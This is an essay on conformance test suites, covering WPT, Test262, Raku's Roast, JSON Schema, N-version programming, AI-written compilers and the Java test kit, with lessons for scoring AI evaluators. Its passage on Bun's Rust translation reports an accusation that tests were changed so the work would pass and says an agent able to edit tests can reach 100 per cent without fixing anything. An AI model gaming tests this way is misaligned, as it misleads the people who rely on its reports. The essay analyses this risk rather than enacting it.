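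Ladybird was still far from ready for ordinary use. In January, Ladybird (2026) announced that real websites would take priority over test suites. Before then, Gmail loaded, but users could not properly click on much of its interface. In August the developers fixed a crash on ChatGPT's logged-in page and another that occurred in an online code editor seconds after the user opened a new file. They had not yet released an alpha version, though most of the work remaining before the alpha was outside the engine, such as automatic updates.

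Some of the problems on real sites were caused by the sites rather than by Ladybird. The websites of *The New York Times* and CNN displayed properly once the browser stopped identifying itself as Ladybird. A conformance test cannot detect this kind of problem, because the site sends different content before the engine has anything to display.

### The weight of character encodings

A browser can pass 90 per cent of WPT and still have trouble with popular sites, partly because the subtests are unevenly spread. Many concern character encodings, the schemes by which computers store letters and symbols as bytes. Ishida's *EUC-JP encoding (form)* checks every character in one older Japanese encoding as the browser submits a form. This file generates more than 7,000 subtests, so the browser runs it in eight parts. An engine with a correct conversion table and a working form can pass thousands of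 them at once.

Shortly after Ladybird's announcement, a WPT contributor with the user name jgraham (presumably James Graham of Mozilla, a member of the first core team) advised against using the pass rate "as a metric for anything". He wrote that encoding tests made up a surprising fraction of the total because they are easy to generate, not because encoding is especially hard. Another commenter checked the dashboard and put the encoding tests at more than half of the roughly two million tests. If they were exactly half, an engine that passed all of them would need to pass only 80 per cent of the rest to meet Apple's requirement.

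A different scoring rule would reduce this effect. The WPT dashboard gives every subtest equal weight. Servo's *WPT Pass Rates* and Servo's *Test Suite Score* explain that Servo's developers instead count each test as one point and award a fraction of the point when only some of its subtests pass. An engine that passes one test with 7,000 subtests and fails ten tests with a single check each would score 99.9 per cent under the dashboard's rule and 9 per cent under Servo's. Neither figure describes the engine well, but they show how much a score depends on the reporting rule, even when everybody accepts the individual results.

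A set of evaluator fixtures could easily become unbalanced in the same way. Plain refusals are easy to produce in bulk, but someone has to read and argue about a reply like the one on door locks, which refuses and then explains. If a set contained 900 plain refusals and 100 mixed replies, a scorer that only searched for "I can't help" could pass 90 per cent of it and misjudge every mixed reply.

### An engineering tool as an entry requirement

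WPT is unbalanced because, as jgraham explained, its maintainers deliberately set out to build a useful engineering tool rather than a good metric. They wanted contributing to be easy so that nobody would hold back a useful test. To produce a fair overall score, they would have had to turn away or reweight tests that engineers find helpful. Interop's smaller selection avoids some of these problems, but jgraham pointed out that the group designs it for browsers that are already complete enough for general use, so it is little help in judging a new browser.

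The total score hardly matters to engineers. In 2023, Servo's developers were replacing the part of their engine that arranges a page, and they compared the old and new versions on one group of WPT tests at a time. On 1 April, the new version scored 18 per cent on the tests for clearing floats, which controls whether text may sit beside a picture, while the old version scored 66 per cent. By 20 July, the new version had reached 64 per cent. The developers could see from the scores where the new code was furthest behind, whether or not the scores reflected Servo's quality as a browser.

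Ladybird's developers also used a test suite for differential testing when they rewrote their CSS parser in another programming language. They ran the old and new parsers on the full test suite, compared the outputs, and deleted the old code only when no differences remained. Two AI evaluators could similarly run their scorers on the same transcripts and compare the results, even before agreeing on the correct verdict for any transcript.

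Others in the discussion defended the use of the pass rate. They said that Apple had imposed it on Ladybird and that no other good measure was available. The Acid tests were out of date, and WPT at least covered a large part of what a browser has to do. One participant argued that just-in-time compilation requires dangerous access to memory, so Apple could reasonably expect newcomers to prove they were serious. Another replied that this would justify demanding good security, but not a minimum level of capability. Open Web Advocacy had made a similar argument about the Digital Markets Act, which permits only measures strictly necessary to protect the device.

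The defence has some merit. The results are public, so a developer can see how far an engine is from the threshold and challenge Apple if it miscounts. A vaguer requirement that engines be good enough would have left newcomers more dependent on Apple's judgement. But Apple could have used the same results better by setting a separate threshold for each part of the web platform, or by limiting how much any one part could contribute. According to one reply to jgraham, Ladybird already publishes its count without the encoding tests because they distort the total so much.

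## JavaScript's Test262 and what it misses

Test262 is a JavaScript test suite based on an unusually exact specification called ECMAScript. Apple requires rival browser engines to pass 80 per cent of the suite's tests. The same committee, TC39, writes the specification and maintains the tests. According to *ECMAScript* (2023), Test262 began in 2010, when suites from Microsoft and Google merged. In September 2016 Ecma International, TC39's parent standards body, counted 23,700 test files. By May 2025 there were over 50,000, according to TC39's *Test262*.

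### Behaviour written as steps

The standard describes each part of the language as a numbered list of steps in English, almost like a program. One list covers the operator "==", which compares two values. If the values are of the same kind, the engine (the program that runs JavaScript) compares them directly. If they are of different kinds, it converts them first. For example, it converts an object to a simple value before comparing it with a number. Two engineers who follow these steps have little room to implement the operator differently.

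A Test262 test is a short JavaScript program that checks such a rule. It opens with a metadata block that must include a description and, for new tests, the identifier of the relevant clause in the standard. An engineer whose engine fails the test can look up the clause and judge whether the engine or the test is wrong. Evaluator fixtures could work the same way if each cited the sentence of the scoring rule that justifies its expected verdict.

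A new feature passes through numbered stages, and TC39 decides by consensus when it may advance. At Stage 2.7, its text is complete and contributors write the tests. The feature needs sufficient testing to reach Stage 3, where TC39 recommends that engine makers build it. To reach Stage 4 and enter the standard, it needs two compatible implementations that pass its Test262 tests.

People used to write the tests after Stage 3, while engine makers were already building the feature, as *reducing wasted effort due to proposal churn* (Ficarra, 2023) shows. *Documenting whether a proposal is ready to ship* (Ehrenberg, 2023) notes that various bugs came to light during that work. With the tests written first, some of those bugs should appear before engine makers implement the feature.

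### When a test and the text disagree

When a test conflicts with the text of the standard, the test is normally treated as wrong. An early entry in TC39's bug list reports that two tests were "invalid as per ES5", the edition then in force. In Mozilla's *Bug 652780*, a contributor going through Firefox's failures traced one group of them to the suite and reported it to the maintainers. Researchers writing a formal version of the standard also found several mistakes in Test262.

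But the specification can also be wrong or differ from practice. The next entry in the same bug list concerns code that was "prohibited in spec but allowed in consensus reality". TC39 can then either ask every engine maker to change or change the specification. It controls both the specification and the tests, so it can correct whichever is wrong. Hickson could edit Acid3 but not the CSS standard, which is partly why the dispute over ":first-child" went on so long.

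Test262 is less useful where the standard deliberately leaves a choice to the engine. Web pages sometimes depend on one particular choice anyway, and Web Platform Tests' *ECMAScript tests* cover some of those cases.

### The standard as a fifth engine

People who write tests by hand tend to write down the result they expect. If the standard contains a mistake that every reader mentally corrects, the tests will probably contain the correction and nobody will notice the mistake. *JEST* (Park, An and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to test the text itself. It uses software to turn the standard's steps into a program that runs JavaScript exactly as the text describes. The tool, also called JEST, then works in four steps.

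1. It generates short JavaScript programs and alters them at random, keeping those that reach new parts of the standard.
2. It runs each program on the executable standard and records the outcome, such as the final values or an error.
3. It adds checks for that outcome, which turns the program into a test.
4. It runs the tests on several engines. The researchers used Google's V8, Oracle's GraalJS, QuickJS and Moddable XS.

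Ordinary differential testing compares engines with one another, and an engine whose result differs from the rest is suspected of having a bug. JEST adds the standard to the comparison as one more version. If one or two of the four engines fail a test, the bug is probably in those engines, but if three or four fail, it is probably in the standard.

One error JEST detected was in the standard's steps for "==". When a program compares the number 42 with an object, the engine converts the object to a simple value by calling a function that the object supplies. If that function throws an error, one would expect the comparison to stop and return the error. The standard puts a question mark in front of a call to specify this, but the mark was missing from the conversion step. Read literally, the text required engines to ignore the error and answer that the two values were not equal.

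JEST applied the standard's text literally, so its test expected the result "false" and no error. The engines threw the error and failed the test. The tool then ranked the parts of the standard by how often failing tests had used them, which led the researchers to the faulty steps. The mistake had been in the text since June 2015, and TC39 corrected it in April 2020. It probably did little harm, because the engines' programmers had implemented what the committee meant.

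Park and colleagues found 44 bugs in the engines and 27 in the standard. They checked by hand where each fault lay and found that the vote had attributed every bug correctly.

| Engines that failed the test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in engines | 38 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bugs in the standard | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17 |

The figure of 27 bugs makes the standard look worse than it was. They had only six root causes, one of which the researchers counted 12 times because it affected many kinds of function. TC39 already knew about five of the six and had fixed them in its next draft. But one mistake, a misspelled variable name, had left the standard without any defined behaviour for "x++", the usual way to add one to a number.

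V8 had only two bugs, both copied from the standard. In 2015 the standard dropped a property called "name" from functions that have no name. V8 followed the new text, while the other three engines kept the property. TC39 later treated the change as an error, so V8 had to change even though it had followed the standard most closely. The vote exposed this mistake only because the other engines had not followed the text. If all four had, they would have matched each other and the standard, and JEST would have reported nothing.

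### Features in combination

Park and colleagues also measured Test262's coverage of the JavaScript standard. In the part they studied, the suite exercised 91.6 per cent of 24,495 statements and 82.9 per cent of 9,596 branches, the points where the text sets out two possible courses. That left about 2,000 statements and 1,600 branches untested.

Even a step that a test reaches may contain a bug the test misses. In the standard, addition and subtraction share most of their steps, so a test of addition marks those steps as covered. A real engine often has separate, faster code for each, so subtraction could be broken even if addition works. In *Feature-Sensitive Coverage for Conformance Testing of Programming Language Implementations*, Park, Youn and colleagues (2023) therefore counted each step separately for every language feature that uses it, and then for every combination of a feature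 with the feature around it. They compared Test262 with a new set of generated tests. The table shows what share Test262 reached of everything that at least one suite reached.

| How the researchers counted steps and branches | Reached by Test262 |
|---|---|
| Once each | 95% |
| Once per feature | 81% |
| Once per combination of two features | 19% |

The last figure is somewhat unfair to Test262, because the researchers built their generator to seek out combinations. But the generated tests also found 42 bugs in four engines, including those of Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and 101 in tools that rewrite JavaScript code. Developers had confirmed 85 of the 143 when the paper appeared. Safari's engine, for example, named a function "async" instead of "f", but only when the function was an asynchronous class method whose name the program computed. A Firefox developer said of another bug that the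 standard had changed at some point and that Test262 did not cover the case.

According to *Exposing Bugs in JavaScript Engines through Test Transplantation and Differential Testing* (2020), all but one of the engines studied routinely ran some version of Test262, and the engines of the three main browsers had similarly high pass rates. Their remaining differences are therefore mostly in behavior the suite does not test. A set of evaluator fixtures could have the same gap. It might contain refusals, replies in French and replies that the harness cut short, but no French refusal that was cut short.

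### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Voting among implementations works only if separately written programs seldom fail on the same input. In the 1980s this also mattered for safety, because engineers had proposed running several independently written programs in critical systems and acting on the majority's answer, a method called N-version programming. Its promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently.

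Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out the same fault from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

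The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one program fails, P₁, is the sum over all 27 programs of *p*ᵢ times the probability that the other 26 succeed. The probability that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail. Using the experiment's failure rates, The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this at about 127 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed together.

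Many of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in close cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Students probably shared faults because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for any of the shared faults, since they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. Shared background does not explain the faults well either, because all the shared faults in their preliminary analysis involved students from both universities.

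### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate, so the results did not apply to N-version programming done properly. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They conceded that one comparison might be unfair, because the UCLA group may have chosen difficult inputs.

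The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input due to different faults. They also found no sign that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent.

Another objection was about size, since the 1986 specification was six pages long and the UCLA one was 64. Knight and Leveson pointed out that both programs were small by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, which would make programs written from it more alike. Their reply does not show that the result holds for large systems, and they had never claimed that it did.

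Their best evidence was a replication, a NASA experiment in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs with a method close to the one the critics recommended. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the analysis, which also rejected independence.

Each side's position is consistent with voting being useful. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average group would have failed on about one.

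### Coding agents make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, and 48 of them passed the screening. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 inputs in a million, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

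Using different companies' products did not prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, but the circle mistake looks more like the geometry mistakes of 1986.

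They also consider their results strong evidence that voting is useful, since it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 before any voting. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members shared an error.

AI evaluators who use language models as judges have reason to worry about this. Suppose three evaluators each misjudge 10 replies in 100. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong on about 3 of the 100. But if all three misjudge the same 10 replies, perhaps those that refuse first and then explain how locks work, the majority will be wrong on all 10. The evaluators will also publish identical figures, and comparing their verdicts won't expose the errors.

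To find such errors, evaluators need a standard other than the vote. Knight and Leveson had a reference program. An evaluator could use verdicts from people who have read the replies carefully, although careful readers can share a blind spot too. Choosing judges from different companies may help less than it seems to. A test that does not rely on a judge's reading, such as having someone try to follow the model's instructions on a lock, is less likely to fail on the same replies.

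## Raku's Roast and suites that serve as the specification

According to Raku's official FAQ, the specification of the Raku programming language, formerly Perl 6, is its test suite, Roast. Raku's designers originally specified the language in prose, in a series of documents called Synopses, and volunteers wrote many of the tests by turning passages into code. Roast's folders still carry the Synopses' numbers, but compiler authors now use the tests to determine what counts as Raku.

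### Versions, corrections and exemptions

New tests, including those for proposed features, go into Roast's main branch. When the developers settle a version of the language, they tag the suite as it stands, and that snapshot defines the version. The first was 6.c, released at Christmas 2015. Corrections to it go into a separate branch, 6.c-errata, so the original snapshot stays intact.

Raku's guide to the suite also explains how an unfinished compiler can use it. To pass a test file officially, a compiler has to run the file unmodified. Until then, its developers may add a comment above a test that names their compiler, gives a reason, and tells the test software to skip the test or mark it as "todo". The guide calls this fudging. They may not change the test itself, and the comment doesn't affect other compilers. By default, a fudged file ends with an error code even if everything else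 in it passes, so nobody should mistake it for a clean pass.

AI evaluators could copy this arrangement. An organisation that disagreed with the expected verdict on the reply about door locks could mark the fixture with its name and a reason. Other evaluators would then see that it disputed the rule, whereas an unexplained failure would look like a fault in its scorer.

The developers treat a released version as a promise, so they have to be careful about what goes into it. Rakudo (2025), the project behind the main Raku compiler, aims to avoid changing any behavior that the 6.c and 6.d suites test. Releases therefore leave out optional tests, which are kept in a directory of appendices. In 2025 the developers also moved the tests for experimental features out of Roast, according to *Raku 2025 Review*.

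Some code got into Roast by accident. Every December, Raku programmers publish an Advent calendar of blog posts with short examples, and some of the examples ended up in the suite. In the Raku IRC logs (2026), a contributor called Coke wrote that there was an argument for having none of them in Roast, and added, "I think that's my fault from pre-xmas". "Pre-xmas" presumably means the months before the 2015 release. The bloggers wanted to show what the language could do, and probably didn't expect anyone to treat their examples as part of its definition.

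### What a specification leaves unsaid

In 2009, when the Synopses were still the specification, Rakudo's developers published a graph of how many tests their compiler passed. People asked whether the language would be ready once the compiler passed them all. One developer replied that nobody could know, because nobody could tell whether the tests covered the whole specification.

Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. A language with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and any of them might go wrong in its own way. Checking that each paragraph of the specification has a test would give only shallow coverage.

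The other difficulty is that a specification implies things it never states. Early versions of Rakudo mixed up a function's variables when the function called itself. The developer wrote tests for the bug but didn't know where to put them. The specification covered functions and variables, but it didn't mention that each call gets its own set of variables, which everybody took for granted.

No one has a list of everything programmers take for granted, so no one can calculate what share of it the tests cover. Park and colleagues could measure Test262's coverage because ECMAScript consists of explicit steps that software can count. Even that calculation is useless once the suite is the specification, because Roast then covers 100 per cent of the specification by definition. The missing test for a function that calls itself would not show up as a gap.

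### How a test becomes a rule

Raku's developers openly made their test suite the specification. A test suite can also replace a written specification in five steps, without anyone deciding that it should.

1. The text is ambiguous, and implementers read it differently.
2. Somebody writing a test needs an expected result and picks one reading.
3. Implementers whose programs fail the test change them to match, often without going back to the text.
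4. Users come to depend on the behaviour.
5. The maintainers can no longer change the test without breaking what those users have built, even if the other reading was better.

JSON Schema, a language for describing what a data file must contain, illustrates the first step. A validator is a program that checks a file against such a description, and many developers test their validators with the same official suite. *Why a formal specification?* reports a September 2015 experiment with five validators whose developers all claimed that they passed the suite. The researchers wrote four small cases on points that the draft specification did not fully define. The validators gave conflicting results on three cases, and only one validator could handle the fourth.

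One case tested the keyword "$ref", which refers to a definition elsewhere in the description. The researchers made it refer to a definition requiring a string of text, and beside it they added a rule requiring a whole number. They then gave the validators the word "hola". If "$ref" overrides the rules beside it, the word is valid because it only has to be a string. If both rules apply, nothing is valid because no value is both a string and a whole number. Three validators accepted the word and two rejected it.

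The researchers ran the same cases again in July 2016, after the validators' developers released new versions. All five validators agreed on two of the disputed cases, including whether two records with the same contents in a different order are equal. They were still split three to two on "$ref", and the researchers blamed the imprecise text.

A test for this case would have ended the split, whichever result its author chose. Developers would have had to change two validators if the author had chosen "valid", and three if the author had chosen "invalid". Organisations that used the changed validators would have seen files pass that used to fail, or the reverse. After rewriting their descriptions to fit the new behaviour, they would have had good reason to oppose a second change.

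The "$ref" experiment stops before those later steps, but they did happen with Acid3's ":first-child" subtest. Browser makers apparently changed their browsers to pass the subtest, and its author later cited their agreement as a reason not to change the rule.

Comparing implementations early can alert a specification's editors to an ambiguity before a test author settles it. JSON Schema's *Introducing: Bowtie* describes a tool that runs the official test suite on many validators (initially 12, in nine programming languages) and publishes the results side by side. Users can also run their own input through all the validators. The tool's author hopes this will help clarify unclear parts of the specification, and suggests generating random inputs to look for disagreements that no test covers yet.

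Ruby's developers settle doubtful points differently. The Ruby Spec Suite is shared by several implementations of the language, and its maintainers insist that it is not a standard and will not become one. They require the latest stable releases of MRI, the main implementation, to pass every test, so when MRI fails a test, the test normally has to change. The suite gives developers of other implementations a readable record of what MRI does, but a mistake in MRI can become the expected result for all of them. AI evaluators have been in a similar position with MMLU, whose original code became the standard for scoring it.

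### Coding agents and the HTML suite

Few people would want to work out a language from thousands of tests if they could read a description of it. But a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, can keep running the suite, looking at failures and editing the code for as long as someone pays for it.

In Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Emil Stenström describes building an HTML parser this way. He picked HTML because it had html5lib-tests, a suite with thousands of difficult fragments, many of them malformed. His first attempt passed less than 1 per cent of the tests. After he had worked on it in his spare time for a couple of months, restarting from scratch once, the parser passed them all, though he still doesn't know how to solve the hardest parts himself.

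Late in the project, Stenström measured which lines of the parser the tests ran, and found that they never reached large parts of it. He reasoned that the tests already covered everything important and told the agent to delete the untested code, although programmers usually take such gaps as a sign that they need more tests. The part that builds the structure of the page shrank from 786 lines to 453, and the parser became faster.

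If a deleted line handled a rule in the HTML standard that no test covered, the parser lost that rule but still passed every test. Stenström worried about this too. He had the agent write a program that generated random malformed pages, and fixed the parser wherever it broke, until it got through three million pages without crashing. This made the parser less likely to crash, but it could still build the wrong structure from a page.

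Stenström relied on the tests because an agent can measure its progress against a suite. He did not need them to make up for a vague text, since HTML has a long and precise written standard.

In *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes giving an agent Stenström's parser, the test suite and eight short prompts. The agent wrote about 9,000 lines of JavaScript. The job took about four hours, during which Willison also bought and decorated a Christmas tree and watched a film. He reports 9,200 passing tests, but the agent's summary lists 8,892 passes in four groups and 13 skipped tests, so the larger figure must include something else. At list prices the work would have cost about $29.

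Soon afterwards, Drew Breunig published a library for phrases such as "3 hours ago" that contains no code. Willison (2026) describes it in *12 posts tagged “conformance-suites”* as a written specification, instructions for coding agents and a set of tests. Users ask an agent to write the program in whatever language they need.

AI evaluators could have agents build their scorers against a shared set of fixtures in the same way. A perfect score on the fixtures would then take little effort and would no longer be evidence that anyone had thought hard about the scoring rule. Fixtures that other people wrote later would be a better check.

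intertwingly's *Campfire, One Short* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a tool that translates web applications into stand-alone programs. The tool's developer tries it on Campfire, a chat application from the company Basecamp, and runs Campfire's own tests on the result. The translated program passed 167 of 288 tests on 11 September and 299 of 300 nine days later. The denominator rose because Basecamp had added twelve tests for new security measures, and the program passed all twelve. Basecamp's programmers had written them for their own purposes and had never seen the translated program. The check was not fully blind, however, because the developer had been working on file uploads, which some of the new tests cover, during the same nine days.

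### Two rewrites

People who rewrite an existing program can also compare the new version with the old one, as Ladybird's developers did with their CSS parser. Andreas Kling did the same when he used coding agents to help move part of Ladybird's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. Test262 covered that part of the engine well, but Kling also required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. According to Willison, Kling finished about 25,000 lines in two weeks with no known regressions. The method preserves any mistakes in the old engine, which was acceptable because Kling wanted to change only the programming language.

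Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, was a larger case. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to eliminate persistent bugs in which the program released memory too early, twice or never. Bun (2026) lists more than a dozen such bugs and related crashes fixed in a single version. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate Bun from the language Zig into Rust. He and his colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and had bought Bun in December 2025.

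Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. The tests make about a million individual checks. The translation took 11 days, used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices, and added more than a million lines of code.

A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News accused the project of getting tests to pass by changing them. Sumner, who posts there as Jarred, replied that the change had not deleted any test files or skipped or weakened any existing test. It altered 28 test files, mostly by adding new tests. One group of tests feeds the parser deeply nested input until it runs out of memory. He had raised the depth in these from 25,000 levels to 200,000 because the Rust version needed less memory per level and no longer ran out at the old depth. The changes are public, so anyone can check this defence. Such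 checks matter because an agent with permission to edit the tests can reach 100 per cent without fixing anything.

The pass rate is also weak evidence of whether the rewrite achieved its purpose. The developers had run their tests on every change to the Zig version, with a tool that detects memory errors, but users still had crashes. The news site devtake pointed out that a 99.8 per cent pass rate showed that Bun's public functions worked, not that its memory handling was safe. The translated code contained about 13,000 blocks marked "unsafe", in which the programmer must do some of the checking that Rust's compiler normally does.

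A low pass rate can also be misleading. *I Don't Know Rust. My AI Is Rewriting PHP in It Anyway* (ekinertac, 2026) describes an AI-written PHP engine that passed only 3,844 of the 22,037 tests (17.4 per cent) in PHP's own suite but could already produce the front page of a WordPress site. Ladybird's users, by contrast, could not properly click on Gmail for some time after the browser passed 90 per cent of WPT.

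### What Roast left open in Raku++

For most of its history, Raku had only one viable compiler, Rakudo, so it was hard to tell how much of the language Roast captured. Rakudo's developers had built the compiler and the suite side by side. If they forgot to test a behavior, there was no other viable compiler whose different handling of it would have revealed the gap.

A rival Raku compiler, written in C++, appeared in July 2026. In *Raku++*, Shitov explains how he built it in under three weeks without typing any of the code himself. He worked from Roast and the published documentation, and did not look at Rakudo's source code. He then compared the result with Rakudo on code that nobody had written as a test.

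| What Shitov measured | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Roast files passed | 1,464 files | 440 (30%) |
| Single Roast tests passed, his count | about 194,000 tests | about 159,000 (82%) |
| Single Roast tests passed, full declared total | about 206,000 tests | about 159,000 (77%) |
| Teaching snippets that gave different results | 3,068 comparisons | 148 |
| User programs with identical output | about 6,800 programs | 39%, later 60% |

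The first row is the strictest because one failure among 200 tests fails the whole file. The next two rows differ in how they treat files that crash. A Roast file normally outputs the number of tests it contains, but a file that the compiler can't parse doesn't run, so it outputs nothing. Shitov's software looks up the planned number in the source code and counts all of those tests as failures. It evidently misses some, since his total is about 12,000 below the full one. As the compiler improves, more files run far enough to output their test counts, so his denominator grows. His headline figure of 82 per cent is the higher of the two, though he calls it "slightly unflattering".

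The teaching snippets came from an online Raku course. Shitov extracted every block of code, ran it under both compilers and compared the output. He discarded blocks that did not run under Rakudo, such as illustrative fragments, and blocks whose output changes from run to run. The remaining 148 differences are about 5 per cent of the 3,068 comparisons. If the 3,068 include the discarded blocks, the true rate is higher. Two rounds of fixes cut the differences to 14.

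The user programs were solutions that many people had submitted to the Weekly Challenge, a series of programming puzzles. Shitov collected 10,428 and left out about 3,600 that Rakudo could not run unattended, that took too long or whose output varied. He counted a program as a match only if the two outputs were identical byte for byte, so a single extra space made it fail. Six prolific authors accounted for about half of the remaining mismatches, because each reused one personal template in hundreds of solutions.

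Some of these differences must come from faults that Roast had already caught, since Raku++ was still failing at least 18 per cent of the tests. But Shitov found other features that passed in Roast and gave wrong results in real programs, such as looking up a value in nested tables or using a list where Raku expects a number. Roast mostly tests features one at a time rather than in the combinations that real programs use.

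His progress on the user programs supports the same conclusion. Over fifteen batches of fixes, the number of programs whose output matched Rakudo's rose by 1,393, from 2,663 to 4,056, while the number of Roast files that passed completely rose only from 433 to 440. Whole files are a coarse measure, and the fixes probably helped with more individual tests than this suggests. Even so, a developer who tracked only the file count would have seen almost no progress.

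### Compilers that pass everything

A compiler that passes all of Roast gives a clearer measure of what the suite leaves out. Raku++ reached that point quickly. *What is Raku++*, Shitov's overview from August, reports that it passed more than 90 per cent of Roast and correctly ran about 88 per cent of the runnable examples in Raku's documentation. On 9 October, when he released a version for a new type of processor, he gave the Roast figure as 100.00 per cent, according to the news collection Planet Raku (2026).

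A third compiler, mutsu, followed in November. Its developer, tokuhirom, built it with Claude in about ten months (tokuhirom, 2026, *YAPC::Tokyo 2026*). It passes all 1,425 of the Roast files that Rakudo runs. Shitov counted 1,464 files in July, so Rakudo seems to leave some out. Mutsu also passes the tests of all 1,340 add-on modules whose tests pass under Rakudo. About 70 reported issues were still open when tokuhirom released version 1.0.

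The developer who had warned in 2009 about gaps in the tests also predicted that no compiler would ever pass all of them, since some contradicted each other, and said that if one did, the first thing to check would be the test software. That prediction has held up less well than the warning about gaps. Raku's developers have had 17 years since then to remove contradictions, and the coding agents did the remaining work.

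Where Roast didn't cover a behaviour, Shitov and tokuhirom both used Rakudo as the standard. Shitov compared outputs with it, and tokuhirom aimed to run the modules that worked under it. Rakudo, the oldest Raku compiler, is therefore a second, unofficial specification, much as MRI is for Ruby. Developers could now take a majority vote among the three compilers on an untested point, but the two new ones would agree with Rakudo partly because they copied it. AI agents also wrote both new compilers, and Ron and colleagues found that programs by different agents often fail on the same inputs.

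## Java's licensed test kit and control over who may be tested

Anyone can download Roast, run it on a new Raku compiler and publish the result. Java also has an official test suite, but the suite's owner decides who may run it. Sun Microsystems created Java and owned the suite until 2010, when Oracle bought Sun. Apache Harmony was an open-source project to write a new implementation of Java. For four years, Sun and then Oracle refused to license the suite to the project on terms it could accept.

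### What the kit certifies

Companies and individuals agree on new versions of Java through the Java Community Process (JCP). One member leads each specification and must supply a reference implementation and a Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK), which is a test suite with the software and instructions for running it. Sun led the specification for Java SE, the standard edition for desktop computers and servers, and Oracle leads it now.

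The Java Community Process' *JCP Procedures* (2019) require a kit to check that an implementation has every function the specification requires and adds none of its own under Java's reserved names. The lead must also give the JCP's executive committee figures on how much of the specification the tests cover. According to Foojay's *OpenJDK Terminology*, every separate build of a Java implementation has to pass the whole kit, which takes a single machine hours or days.

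A pass also has legal effects. Oracle's *JSR 403 Spec Java SE 28* (2026), the licence for the specification due in March 2027, grants the right to distribute an independent implementation only if it passes the kit. That right covers Oracle's patents on anything in the specification. Without a pass, a programmer who wrote a flawless Java implementation from the published text could not call it compatible or assure its users that they were safe from patent claims.

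InfoQ's *Apache Harmony Questions Sun Regarding JCK License Terms* (2007) reported that Harmony had more than 95 per cent of Java 5's programming interface and could run common programs such as the web server Tomcat. Harmony was unfinished and would have failed the kit's tests then, but without the kit its developers could not have certified a finished version either.

### Apache's letter to Sun

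The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, started Harmony in May 2005 and began asking Sun for the kit in August 2006. Sun would provide it free of charge, but only with a "field of use" restriction, which limited what people could do with the tested software. On 10 April 2007, *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* (Magnusson, 2007) gave Sun 30 days to offer an acceptable licence or explain publicly why it could not.

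The Apache Software Foundation's *FAQ Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* gives the example of someone who runs a tested copy of Harmony on an ordinary Dell desktop. Under Sun's terms, this person could not freely use the same software if the same computer were put in a cabinet and used as an information kiosk in a shopping mall or as part of an airport X-ray machine, even though the software's compatibility would not have changed.

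Magnusson's main argument was contractual. Sun had signed the JCP's participation agreement, which forbids a specification lead from imposing any condition that limits a licensee's right to create or distribute an independent implementation. He added that open-source licences do not allow restrictions on use, so Apache could not have released the tested software under any open-source licence, including its own. Sun had also publicly promised that open-source projects would be able to implement the specifications it led. Magnusson did not criticise the tests themselves in the letter.

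Apache already had more than 15 other test kits from Sun without such a restriction, including the one for enterprise Java (the edition for large business systems). Apache said it would also refuse an exception that covered only Apache-licensed code. Other open-source projects would still have faced the restriction, and Apache's licence lets anyone redistribute its code under different terms.

### The case for control

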